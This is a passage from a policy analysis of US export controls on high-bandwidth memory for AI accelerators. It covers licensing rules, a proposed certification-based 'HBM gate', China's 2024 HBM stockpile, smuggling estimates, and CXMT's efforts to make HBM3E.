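The licence requirement applies to HBM going to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller also needs a licence to supply HBM anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, provided the seller knows or has reason to know who the buyer is. A Chinese designer therefore cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia, unless it hides the connection.

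The bureau presumes that it will approve applications from foreign companies with plants in China and deny all others for shipments to the embargoed countries. A temporary general licence, which expires on 31 December 2026, also covers some HBM that passes through factories in China on its way to customers elsewhere.

All these tests concern where the memory is going, who owns the buyer and how fast the parts are. An HBM gate would test for governance features instead, and would often give the opposite result.

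| Buyer of HBM | December 2024 rule | HBM gate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designer in China, certified accelerator | Presumption of denial | Supply |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese designer, certified accelerator | Licence needed because of the parent | Supply |
| American company's plant in China, uncertified accelerator | Presumption of approval | Refuse |
| Designer in a country without an embargo, uncertified accelerator | No licence needed | Refuse |

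The two agree on the case that matters most today, a Chinese designer who wants imported HBM for uncertified logic dies from SMIC.

### License Exception HBM

The bureau also created an exception for some older memory, and the procedure it wrote is the closest thing in present law to a count of HBM stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, section 740.25 of the export regulations, lets a seller ship without a licence if the transaction meets these conditions:

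1. The seller has its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of allied countries, which includes South Korea and Japan. It has no ultimate parent in an embargoed country.
2. The memory has a density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.
3. The company that designed the finished chip buys the memory directly.
4. The seller ships the memory directly to the packaging plant. Distributors may not take part, and the only permitted middlemen are freight and customs agents whom the plant has hired.
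5. The plant is not at a facility in an embargoed country that also makes advanced chips.
6. If the plant belongs to an American company or one from certain friendly countries, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other plant must send the finished devices back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number shipped.
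7. The finished device stays below the performance limits for controlled processors, apart from some work under the temporary general licence.

Very little HBM meets the density condition. HBM3E and HBM2E are well above the limit of 3.3. HBM2 at its top speed is almost exactly at the limit and would qualify only if the stack were larger than 93 square millimetres. A slower HBM2 stack that delivers 256 gigabytes per second has a density of about 2.8, so it qualifies.

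The Bureau of Industry and Security requires devices to be sent back because it trusts some plants less than others. According to its notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), the requirement lets the seller confirm that nobody has diverted the memory to an unauthorised user.

Suppose a Korean maker ships 100,000 slow HBM2 stacks to a Chinese-owned packaging plant, which mounts four in each device. A perfect run would produce 25,000 devices. If only 24,800 devices come back, 800 stacks are missing, or 0.8 percent of the shipment. The seller has to record the count, but the gap is not a "red flag" under the regulations because it does not exceed 1 percent. If only 24,700 devices come back, 1,200 stacks are missing, or 1.2 percent, which is a red flag.

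Until the seller resolves the red flag, it may not pass the finished devices on to the designer or ship any more HBM to that designer or that plant. If the gap remains unexplained, the seller must report it to the bureau within 60 days of finding it. The report must give the date, the quantities shipped and returned, the companies involved, the end use and the steps taken so far. The bureau expected to receive about ten such reports a year.

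A tolerance of 1 percent lets 1,000 of every 100,000 stacks go missing without a report, enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each. At 400,000 stacks a month, that would be 48,000 stacks a year, enough for 6,000 accelerators before packaging losses. That number is small by the standards of large data centres, but a plant that learned the limit could divert 1 percent every time.

Ordinary waste is a bigger problem for the method. The count includes only stacks in finished devices, so a plant that really loses 3 percent of its stacks in packaging would raise a red flag with every batch. The seller would hear the same explanation each time and have little reason to doubt a good customer.

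The exception also provides no evidence of how the count would work for newer memory such as HBM3E. It applies mostly to old memory used with modest processors, because the finished devices have to stay below the performance limits, and a plant has much less to gain by stealing HBM2 than HBM3E.

### Turning the count into a certification check

Under the exception, the seller gets the finished device back before the customer receives it, which is useful because someone other than the buyer can then test the accelerator. Today the seller checks how many stacks are inside and whether the processor is below the performance limits. An HBM gate would replace the performance test with a test for the required features and would apply to all HBM and all countries.

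Another batch might contain 100,000 HBM3E stacks for accelerators that use eight each. The maker records the serial numbers and ships the stacks to an approved packaging plant, which can build 12,500 accelerators. If 250 fail, the plant sends them back as scrap, with 2,000 stacks inside, and sends the other 12,250 to an inspection depot. Inspectors there obtain a signed statement from each accelerator's guarantee processor, the security chip in the design by Petrie and colleagues, and read the serial numbers of the accelerator's stacks. If all 12,250 pass, the inspectors have accounted for 98,000 stacks in certified accelerators and 2,000 in scrap, and can release the goods. If 100 accelerators cannot produce a valid statement, the inspectors hold them, and the maker stops supplying the designer until the designer explains the 800 stacks not accounted for.

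Inspection after packaging cannot stop a dishonest plant from keeping a whole batch. The HBM maker would then refuse to supply more, but the plant would still have 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 uncertified accelerators if all of them worked. The maker could reduce this risk by shipping 10,000 stacks at a time and sending each new lot only after the previous one had passed inspection. The plant could then build at most 1,250 accelerators before losing its supply.

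Most accelerators would probably not need the detour, because TSMC packages them in Taiwan and the current exception lets a Taiwanese plant confirm its work in writing. Under a gate, such a plant could also report each accelerator's certification status when it confirms its work, and inspectors could test just a sample.

US law already has the kind of rule this would need. The requirement that covers Chinese-owned companies abroad depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. The bureau could write a similar requirement for sellers who know, or have reason to know, that a packager will join the memory to an uncertified logic die. It could also presume approval for certified accelerators and denial for the rest. Congress or the bureau would still have to decide that missing governance features are a ground for refusing an export, which neither has done.

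The December 2024 rule also contains a provision that would suit a lock in the memory's base die. An exporter who would need permission to ship hardware also needs permission to send a software key that gives access to it or renews a licence to use it, even if the customer received earlier keys lawfully. The United States could therefore refuse, under existing law, to renew such a lock's keys for a country that had left an agreement.

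### The foundry rule and chips without HBM

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package has few enough transistors.

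Packages without HBM do get a higher limit, but only from 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits as follows.

| Date of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion transistors |
| 2027 | 30 billion transistors | 35 billion transistors |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion transistors | 40 billion transistors |

The text gives no separate figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error. Foundries can calculate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process, so they do not have to rely on the designer's figure.

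US law thus already treats the absence of HBM as evidence that a chip is less suitable for large-scale AI, which is the first premise of the backstop argument. The higher limit also gives designers a modest reason to leave HBM out, since from 2029 doing so will allow them a third more transistors. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits roughly 226 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors take up about 133 square millimetres and 40 billion about 177. Both areas are small compared with the largest printable die, which is about 850 square millimetres, and both transistor counts are well below the H100's 80 billion. One such chip would do little to weaken the controls, but thousands linked together could weaken them substantially if other kinds of memory can supply data fast enough.

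An HBM gate would make more sense if it were based on the package's total memory bandwidth rather than on whether the memory counts as HBM. Otherwise, a designer could use enough GDDR7 to match the bandwidth of an older HBM accelerator and still get the more generous limit.

The bureau has also shown under this rule that it can run whitelists. It keeps one of approved chip designers and another of approved packaging companies. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could at first use the procedure without applying, but since 13 April 2026 they have had to seek approval. Applicants lose their provisional status after 180 days if they are still not on the list. CNAS's proposed whitelist for HBM buyers could start from these lists, although they too are based on vetting companies, not the features of chips.

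### HBM inside H200 exports to China

The HBM entry has changed little since it took effect. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the government has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024. However, the treatment of finished accelerators has changed, and some that contain HBM can now be lawfully exported to China.

On 13 January 2026 the bureau announced the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now decides case by case whether to license sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, instead of presuming it will deny them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that a chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes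 per second. For each model, an exporter may sell to China at most half as many chips as it has sold for use in the United States since the model's launch.

IAPS cites an estimate that this cap would initially allow up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, so 900,000 of them would bring 5.4 million stacks into China. The December 2024 rule would deny Chinese buyers the same stacks if they ordered them separately from the accelerators. IAPS also cites a range for China's yearly production of 227,400 to 606,400, measured in accelerators of the H200's generation. On those figures, the initial cap equals about one and a half to four years of Chinese production.

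These imports weaken the case that control of HBM limits China's computing power, although they do not directly help an uncertified fab because the HBM arrives attached to Nvidia's own logic dies. They also put large numbers of accelerators without governance features beyond the reach of any foundry mandate. IAPS points out that an H200 has no "kill-switch" and that the bureau has almost no leverage over the chips once they are in China. Buyers must promise to secure the chips physically and keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely, but the bureau would have trouble even detecting a violation.

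A certification scheme could use the policy's requirement that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship the same chips to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial. Officials could therefore inspect every accelerator that enters China under the policy before it leaves the United States. The test now verifies performance and, according to IAPS, creates a legal basis for charging a 25 percent fee. The government could add a test for the features in a foundry mandate, at least for new models that had them.

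### CXMT and the bills in Congress

TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026) reports that the Pentagon included SMIC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, in the June 2026 update of its list of Chinese military companies. That list mainly affects business with the Pentagon and does not by itself stop CXMT from buying American tools. The Commerce Department's Entity List matters more for exports because it requires licences for sales to named companies. In April 2026 CNAS described a bill in Congress as adding restrictions on CXMT, which suggests that the company was not then subject to all the restrictions that applied to SMIC.

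The December 2024 rule restricts some of what a Chinese HBM maker needs. It covers machines that etch through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in a stack, and machines that expose the ends of the vias for bonding. It also redefines advanced DRAM by density to include HBM, which extends the existing restrictions on supplying plants that make advanced chips. How much these controls hold CXMT back depends on the tools it already has.

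The bill that CNAS described, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would go further. It lists CXMT among companies of concern in its findings. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill as introduced on 2 April 2026 would ban sales and servicing of the most essential chipmaking tools throughout China, except at plants under American or allied control, and would restrict all of CXMT's plants. CNAS lists immersion lithography and cryogenic etching machines among the tools. The bill thus concerns the second premise of the backstop argument, that nobody else can make usable HBM in quantity. The existing rule would still cover sales of finished stacks.

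Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers had moved to add the MATCH Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The other, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their advanced chips.

The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes versions of all three, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said in the article that the MATCH Act is now softer but would still bar the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. He also said the bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China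 for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Press accounts mention no change to the HBM entry. The House could vote within days.

If the bill passes, an administration will find it harder to trade away some chip controls in negotiations with China. But an 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, well before a foundry mandate with new security hardware could cover most accelerators.

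## Stockpiles, smuggling and memory inside other chips

The fourth premise is that memory stays where its makers send it. The December 2024 controls are the only large test of this so far, and the biggest leak came before they took effect. By the compliance date, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for more than a million of Huawei's leading accelerators.

### Thirteen million stacks

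Buyers had plenty of warning that HBM might be restricted. In August 2024, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and some startups had been buying more Samsung HBM since early that year because they expected restrictions. One of their sources said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. In September, Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said HBM should go to the United States and its allies rather than China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM... Korean Companies on Alert*. AI Frontiers counts nine months of such signals before the rule appeared.

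The figure of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which traces 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the four weeks between the announcement and the compliance date. AI Frontiers gives the same total and last-month figure but attributes all 13 million to Samsung. Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to get its memory into the leading Western accelerators. The last month's purchases were probably worth over $1 billion, which is only about $140 per stack.

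The HBM rule did not yet apply to these sales. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to it. Samsung says it complies with export rules (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

### What the Ascend 910C contained

TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found TSMC logic dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The Samsung and SK hynix parts were in separate samples, according to *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had stopped making and selling it. SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since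 2020, so its stacks probably reached Huawei through a third party.

The teardown shows where the memory came from but not when Huawei got it. The manufacturing date in each stack's register could reveal this, since a stack made in March 2025 cannot have come from the 2024 stockpile. A government could distinguish old stock from smuggled memory by buying a few accelerators and reading the memory's registers, provided Huawei had left the test port accessible.

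The 910C is also weak evidence about uncertified fabs, because its logic dies came from TSMC, which a foundry mandate would bind. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) reported that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. It estimated that Huawei acquired 2.9 million of these dies by buying through another company to get around US restrictions. Each die works with four HBM stacks, so the dies would need 11.6 million stacks, close to the 13 million that China had gathered. Huawei could therefore build accelerators through 2025 with little help from SMIC and no new memory. The supply of memory tests the backstop argument only now that SMIC makes the logic dies.

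### How long the stockpile lasts

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 80 percent of packaged accelerators work. A failed package wastes its memory, so the memory used is:

memory used = working accelerators × gigabytes in each ÷ packaging yield

| Item | Memory (million GB) | Stacks (million) |
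|---|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 208.0 | 13.0 |
| Huawei's 80 percent | 166.4 | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) | 24.0 | 1.5 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (128 GB each) | 97.6 | 6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 44.8 | 2.8 |

A 910C takes eight stacks, so 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions that packaging yield and Huawei's share are both 80 percent. With a 70 percent yield, the remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs, and with a 90 percent yield it would be enough for 410,000. Changing Huawei's share by ten percentage points has the same effect.

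Other estimates also suggest that the stockpile will last only a limited time. In March 2025 the think tank CSIS judged that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, assuming no packaging losses, and they expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

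The stockpile also becomes outdated. Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, which is too slow for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 flagship that uses HBM. Even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks. Huawei can therefore use the old stacks only in an old design. A state that stockpiled memory before leaving an agreement would likewise have to keep replacing its stockpile or keep building outdated accelerators.

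### Signs that memory still gets in

In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged that Korean HBM was still reaching China inside simple finished chips, which US rules judge by their processors rather than their memory. SemiAnalysis had disclosed the scheme privately in January. By September Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the revenues of the companies they suspected had returned to normal, but they warned that other sources might exist.

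Epoch AI later used the same kind of evidence to conclude that HBM smuggling continued in 2026. Two distributors that analysts suspect of involvement publish their revenue every month. Epoch treats any revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. The estimate for 2025 is enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs. That would have let Huawei save the same amount of its stockpile and build 430,000 910Cs in 2026 instead of 280,000. The estimate for 2026 is enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs.

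If the 80 percent packaging yield applies here too, these figures imply about 30 million gigabytes of smuggled HBM in 2025 (worth $450 million at Epoch AI's price) and 12 million in 2026 ($180 million). Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario.

The 2026 figure looks especially unreliable. World DRAM revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter, while shipments hardly grew, so a memory distributor could have earned far more without selling more stacks. The assumed price matters just as much. If smuggled memory sold for $60 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a quarter as much memory, or enough for 20,000 accelerators. Both errors would make the estimate too high. But the estimate covers only two companies and leaves out anyone else who might be moving HBM into China.

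The type of smuggled memory is also uncertain. Epoch assumes that smugglers brought in HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but the trade SemiAnalysis described in April 2025 was in HBM2E. Smuggled HBM2E would have been useful for the 910C but not for the 950DT.

### Prices on the grey market

Recent reporting supports the view that some trade continues. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese chipmakers increasingly sought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. A week later, Stan summarised an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

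According to the same investigation, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK hynix replied that they comply with export rules. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous dealers, and The Information could not establish the extent of the smuggling. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the evidence included no shipment volumes, seizures or company names.

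HBM prices elsewhere fell in the second quarter of 2026, so a rise to $4,000 a unit in China mainly reflects scarcity there. The volume smuggled is unknown, but it is evidently much less than Chinese designers want. At $4,000 each, four units would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that a whole Ascend 950DT sells for around $20,000. Reuters reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Few commercial buyers could afford such costs for long, but a government that considered domestic accelerators a matter of national security might pay them.

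If Huawei's customers do buy their own memory, enforcement also becomes harder, because memory makers would have to recognise dozens of cloud companies and their intermediaries instead of one well-known name. A whitelist that excluded them all by default would avoid this problem.

### Which leaks a stack count would catch

An HBM gate would need a full count of stacks, and the table applies such a count to the leaks so far. The figures for diverted memory are implied by Epoch's speculative estimate.

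| Source of memory | Million GB | Result of a full count |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before 2 December 2024 | 96 | Visible, but no rule against it |
| Bought from 2 to 31 December 2024 | 112 | Visible, but no rule against it |
| Diverted in 2025 | 30 | Missing after packaging |
| Diverted in 2026 | 12 | Missing after packaging |
| Inside H20 accelerators sold to China | about 140 | Accounted for |

With a count, governments would have known by the autumn of 2024 that Chinese companies were buying millions more stacks than they were putting into accelerators. They might then have acted sooner, but the count itself would not have given them the power to stop a lawful sale or take back the stockpiled memory.

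It would have worked much better against HBM diverted inside simple finished chips. These chips are not certified accelerators, so every stack in them would show up as missing as soon as the packager reported its output. The current US procedure for older HBM would be less useful, because a weak processor with the right number of stacks passes its checks.

Counting stacks can fail to flag large amounts of HBM imported inside weaker accelerators, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic performance but carries 96 gigabytes of HBM. The imports therefore comprised nearly 1.5 million chips with roughly 140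 million gigabytes of HBM, about two-thirds as much as the whole stockpile. If the H20 had been certified, a stack count would have recorded all this memory as properly used.

Whether somebody would take memory out of a working accelerator depends on that accelerator's processor. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, and its six stacks would fill one and a half Ascend 950DTs, each with about half that rate. After packaging losses, the memory would support about 0.6 H100-equivalents, so dismantling the H200 would lose about two-fifths of its computing power. The H20's memory matches the smaller 950DT's in capacity and bandwidth, but the 950DT's processor is more than three times as fast, so a designer who could use the stacks would gain computing power. Owners still have a good reason to leave H20s intact, because the chips are well suited to decode, the stage in which a language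 model writes its answer and memory bandwidth matters most.

Accelerators that combine a lot of memory with a weak processor would therefore need the closest monitoring under a certification scheme. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would help, because an accelerator that stopped requesting its three-monthly update would attract attention.

### Smuggling memory and smuggling accelerators

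Loose memory is far easier to move than finished accelerators. An HBM2E stack covers about 110 square millimetres and is about 0.7 millimetres tall, so all 13 million stacks, without trays or boxes, would fit into roughly one cubic metre. The stacks for a thousand Ascend 910Cs would take up less than a litre, while a thousand Nvidia accelerators usually travel in about 125 servers weighing well over 100 kilograms each.

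Server smuggling leaves more evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Physical counts can also expose gaps. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 graphics processors at the sites of a cloud company that had imported at least 136,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. In one US case, prosecutors allege that defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over illegal server exports, according to the Associated Press article *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

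Smuggling has continued despite this evidence. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover almost 300,000. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted accelerators, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no comparable set of cases for HBM. The HBM estimates are based on two companies' revenues, and the recent reports rely on anonymous sources.

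Nobody outside China can trace a stack once it is there, because reading its serial number requires access to the stack or the accelerator that contains it. A server's owner, by contrast, may need software, repairs or spare parts from the manufacturer.

Two features of HBM help enforcement. First, few companies make, distribute and package it. SemiAnalysis could spot the alleged diversion from monthly sales figures because the trade ran through a handful of firms, whereas the market for smuggled accelerators in China has had 70 or more sellers. Second, loose memory is useless without matching logic dies and a capable packaging plant. Stacks are also fragile, and Stan reports that many smuggled stacks crack or warp in transit. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance before the memory leaves the packager than afterwards.

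### Advance notice as the largest leak

Advance notice of the controls let China import far more memory openly than it obtained through smuggling. In the last four weeks before the compliance date alone, it imported 112 million gigabytes, nearly three times what Epoch's estimate implies for smuggling in 2025 and 2026 together.

If the rule had taken effect on publication, the stockpile would have been 6 million stacks instead of 13 million. On Epoch's assumptions, Huawei would have received 4.8 million of them and used 1.5 million in 910Bs. The remaining 3.3 million would have been enough for about 330,000 working 910Cs. Huawei actually built an estimated 610,000 and still had stacks left over. Without the four weeks' notice, the stock would have run out during 2025 instead of lasting into 2026.

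AI Frontiers recommends imposing future controls with as little warning as possible, even if allies have not all agreed. That advice is hard to follow for an HBM gate, because the gate would accompany a foundry mandate that governments would have to negotiate or pass into law, probably over years and in public. Every buyer would know about it in advance. Imposing the gate without warning could also make South Korea less cooperative.

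Governments could instead limit shipments while they negotiate. A monthly cap would prevent a rush like the one in December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 6 million stacks in the roughly nine months before the announcement, or about 670,000 a month. A cap at that level would have kept out more than 6 million of the 7 million stacks that arrived in the last month. Because of the current shortage, the cap would cost Korean makers little, and a sudden rush is less likely than in 2024.

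But a monthly cap would not be enough for a long negotiation. At 670,000 stacks a month, a buyer could accumulate 16 million in two years, more than the Chinese stockpile. The limit would have to apply to unused memory, so that a buyer received a new lot only after showing that the last one was in finished accelerators.

The existing US export ban already prevents China from lawfully building a second stockpile. If the United States relaxed the ban, as Chinese officials have asked, before an HBM gate was ready, Chinese buyers could stockpile again, and they would know from experience how much memory to buy.

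## How much HBM China can make itself

The second premise, that usable quantities of HBM come only from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, is still nearly true. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume as late as 25 November 2026. But CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, has started making small quantities of HBM3E, and analysts expect it to expand quickly. Once the imported stock is gone, an uncertified Chinese fab will depend mainly on CXMT's output and smuggled HBM.

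### CXMT's route to HBM3E

Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the city government of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, when Samsung, SK hynix and Micron already dominated DRAM and its patents. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's technology to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents from a later owner and hired engineers from Qimonda and from American, Korean and Taiwanese companies. Hefei's investment vehicles put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan that year.

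Investors who waited that long for ordinary DRAM to become profitable can probably tolerate poor HBM yields too, especially if the central government wants the memory for strategic reasons.

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 percent of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, not far below Micron's 385,000. Nearly all of its output is ordinary memory for computers and phones. At the end of 2025, only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers went to HBM.

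CXMT began with HBM2 and then gave customers samples of HBM3. It did not produce HBM3 in volume in 2026, although forecasters had expected it to. In June, Wang and colleagues judged that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3 and was having even more trouble with the twelve-layer version. They thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3, because its customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

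By October CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun producing it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, which means running wafers before the process is proven, and puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

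One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests. Under the JEDEC standards, HBM3 has two-thirds of the bandwidth of HBM3E. CXMT's memory will also cost more than the foreign equivalent, because only 20 to 30 percent of what it makes works, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. One of the two versions that CXMT has sent out includes changes meant to improve the yield.

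These yield figures come from two anonymous people, but they agree with an earlier estimate. In June, Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 at about 25 percent and expected a lower yield for twelve-layer HBM3E. A similar yield on HBM3E four months later would be modest progress, unless CXMT's samples have fewer than twelve layers.

### Huawei's own memory and the smaller makers

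Huawei also ships HBM under its own name, and Downing notes that the company has not said who makes it. The larger version of the Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory that Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM in the 950DT comes from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, and smugglers. If much of Huawei's HBM is relabeled Korean memory, counting its sales as Chinese production would overstate how much HBM China makes.

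Huawei is at least designing HBM, and plans to disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that Huawei, CXMT and both Korean companies will present research at a chip-design conference in San Francisco in February 2027.

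A maker with slow DRAM could raise a stack's bandwidth by adding data connections. Each of the 950DT's four stacks must deliver about 1,000 gigabytes per second. With 1,024 data connections per stack, each would have to run at 7.8 gigabits per second, which is faster than the HBM3 standard allows. With 2,048, each would need only 3.9 gigabits per second, but the stack would also need finer wiring to the logic die. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM of this sort, outside the JEDEC standards, to close the bandwidth gap.

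Such a design would make each stack more useful but would not increase the number of working stacks. It would also affect an HBM gate, because custom memory need not carry JEDEC's serial-number register. Inspectors who opened an Ascend might then have to identify the memory's maker from the dies themselves.

The other Chinese makers add little to the total for now. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Two more DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, may have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

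### Where a stack can fail

The first difficulty is making the DRAM die. Leading makers print the finest layers of their newer DRAM with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which export controls keep out of China. CXMT uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which need several exposures to print the same fine pattern, and each extra exposure adds cost and raises the risk of defects.

This has slowed CXMT but not stopped it. Most of its output in 2026 uses its fourth-generation process, which is roughly equivalent to what the industry calls 1z. The next generation, equivalent to 1a, is also possible without EUV, as Micron has shown. But HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, because the die is larger, and so more likely to contain a defect, and must meet stricter performance requirements. A mature 1z process yields 85 to 90 percent working dies, while Wang and colleagues estimate that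 CXMT's yield for HBM dies is about 35 percent.

The maker then has to etch thousands of deep, narrow holes into the silicon, line them, and fill them with copper to form the vertical connections. A void in the copper or a misshapen hole can ruin the die. To thin the wafer, the maker glues it to a carrier, and the thinned silicon can easily crack or warp.

Manufacturers bond the dies either by pressing them together with heat through an adhesive film or by melting all the solder at once and then filling the gaps with resin. Analysts disagree about which method CXMT uses. The heat from either method stresses the stack, and a crack or a bad joint in one layer can make all the others useless.

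Epoch AI has listed the tools that China needs for hybrid bonding, a newer technique that joins copper pads directly, without solder. Most of the steps in hybrid bonding also occur in ordinary HBM production.

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Cover Lam Research but not Tokyo Electron |
| Lining and filling them | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
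| Grinding the wafer thin | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Holding the wafer on a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Hybrid bonding of dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls thus restrict making the die and its vertical connections far more than they restrict stacking the dies. CXMT can also draw on China's large packaging industry and has worked for some time with Tongfu Microelectronics, one of the leading packaging firms.

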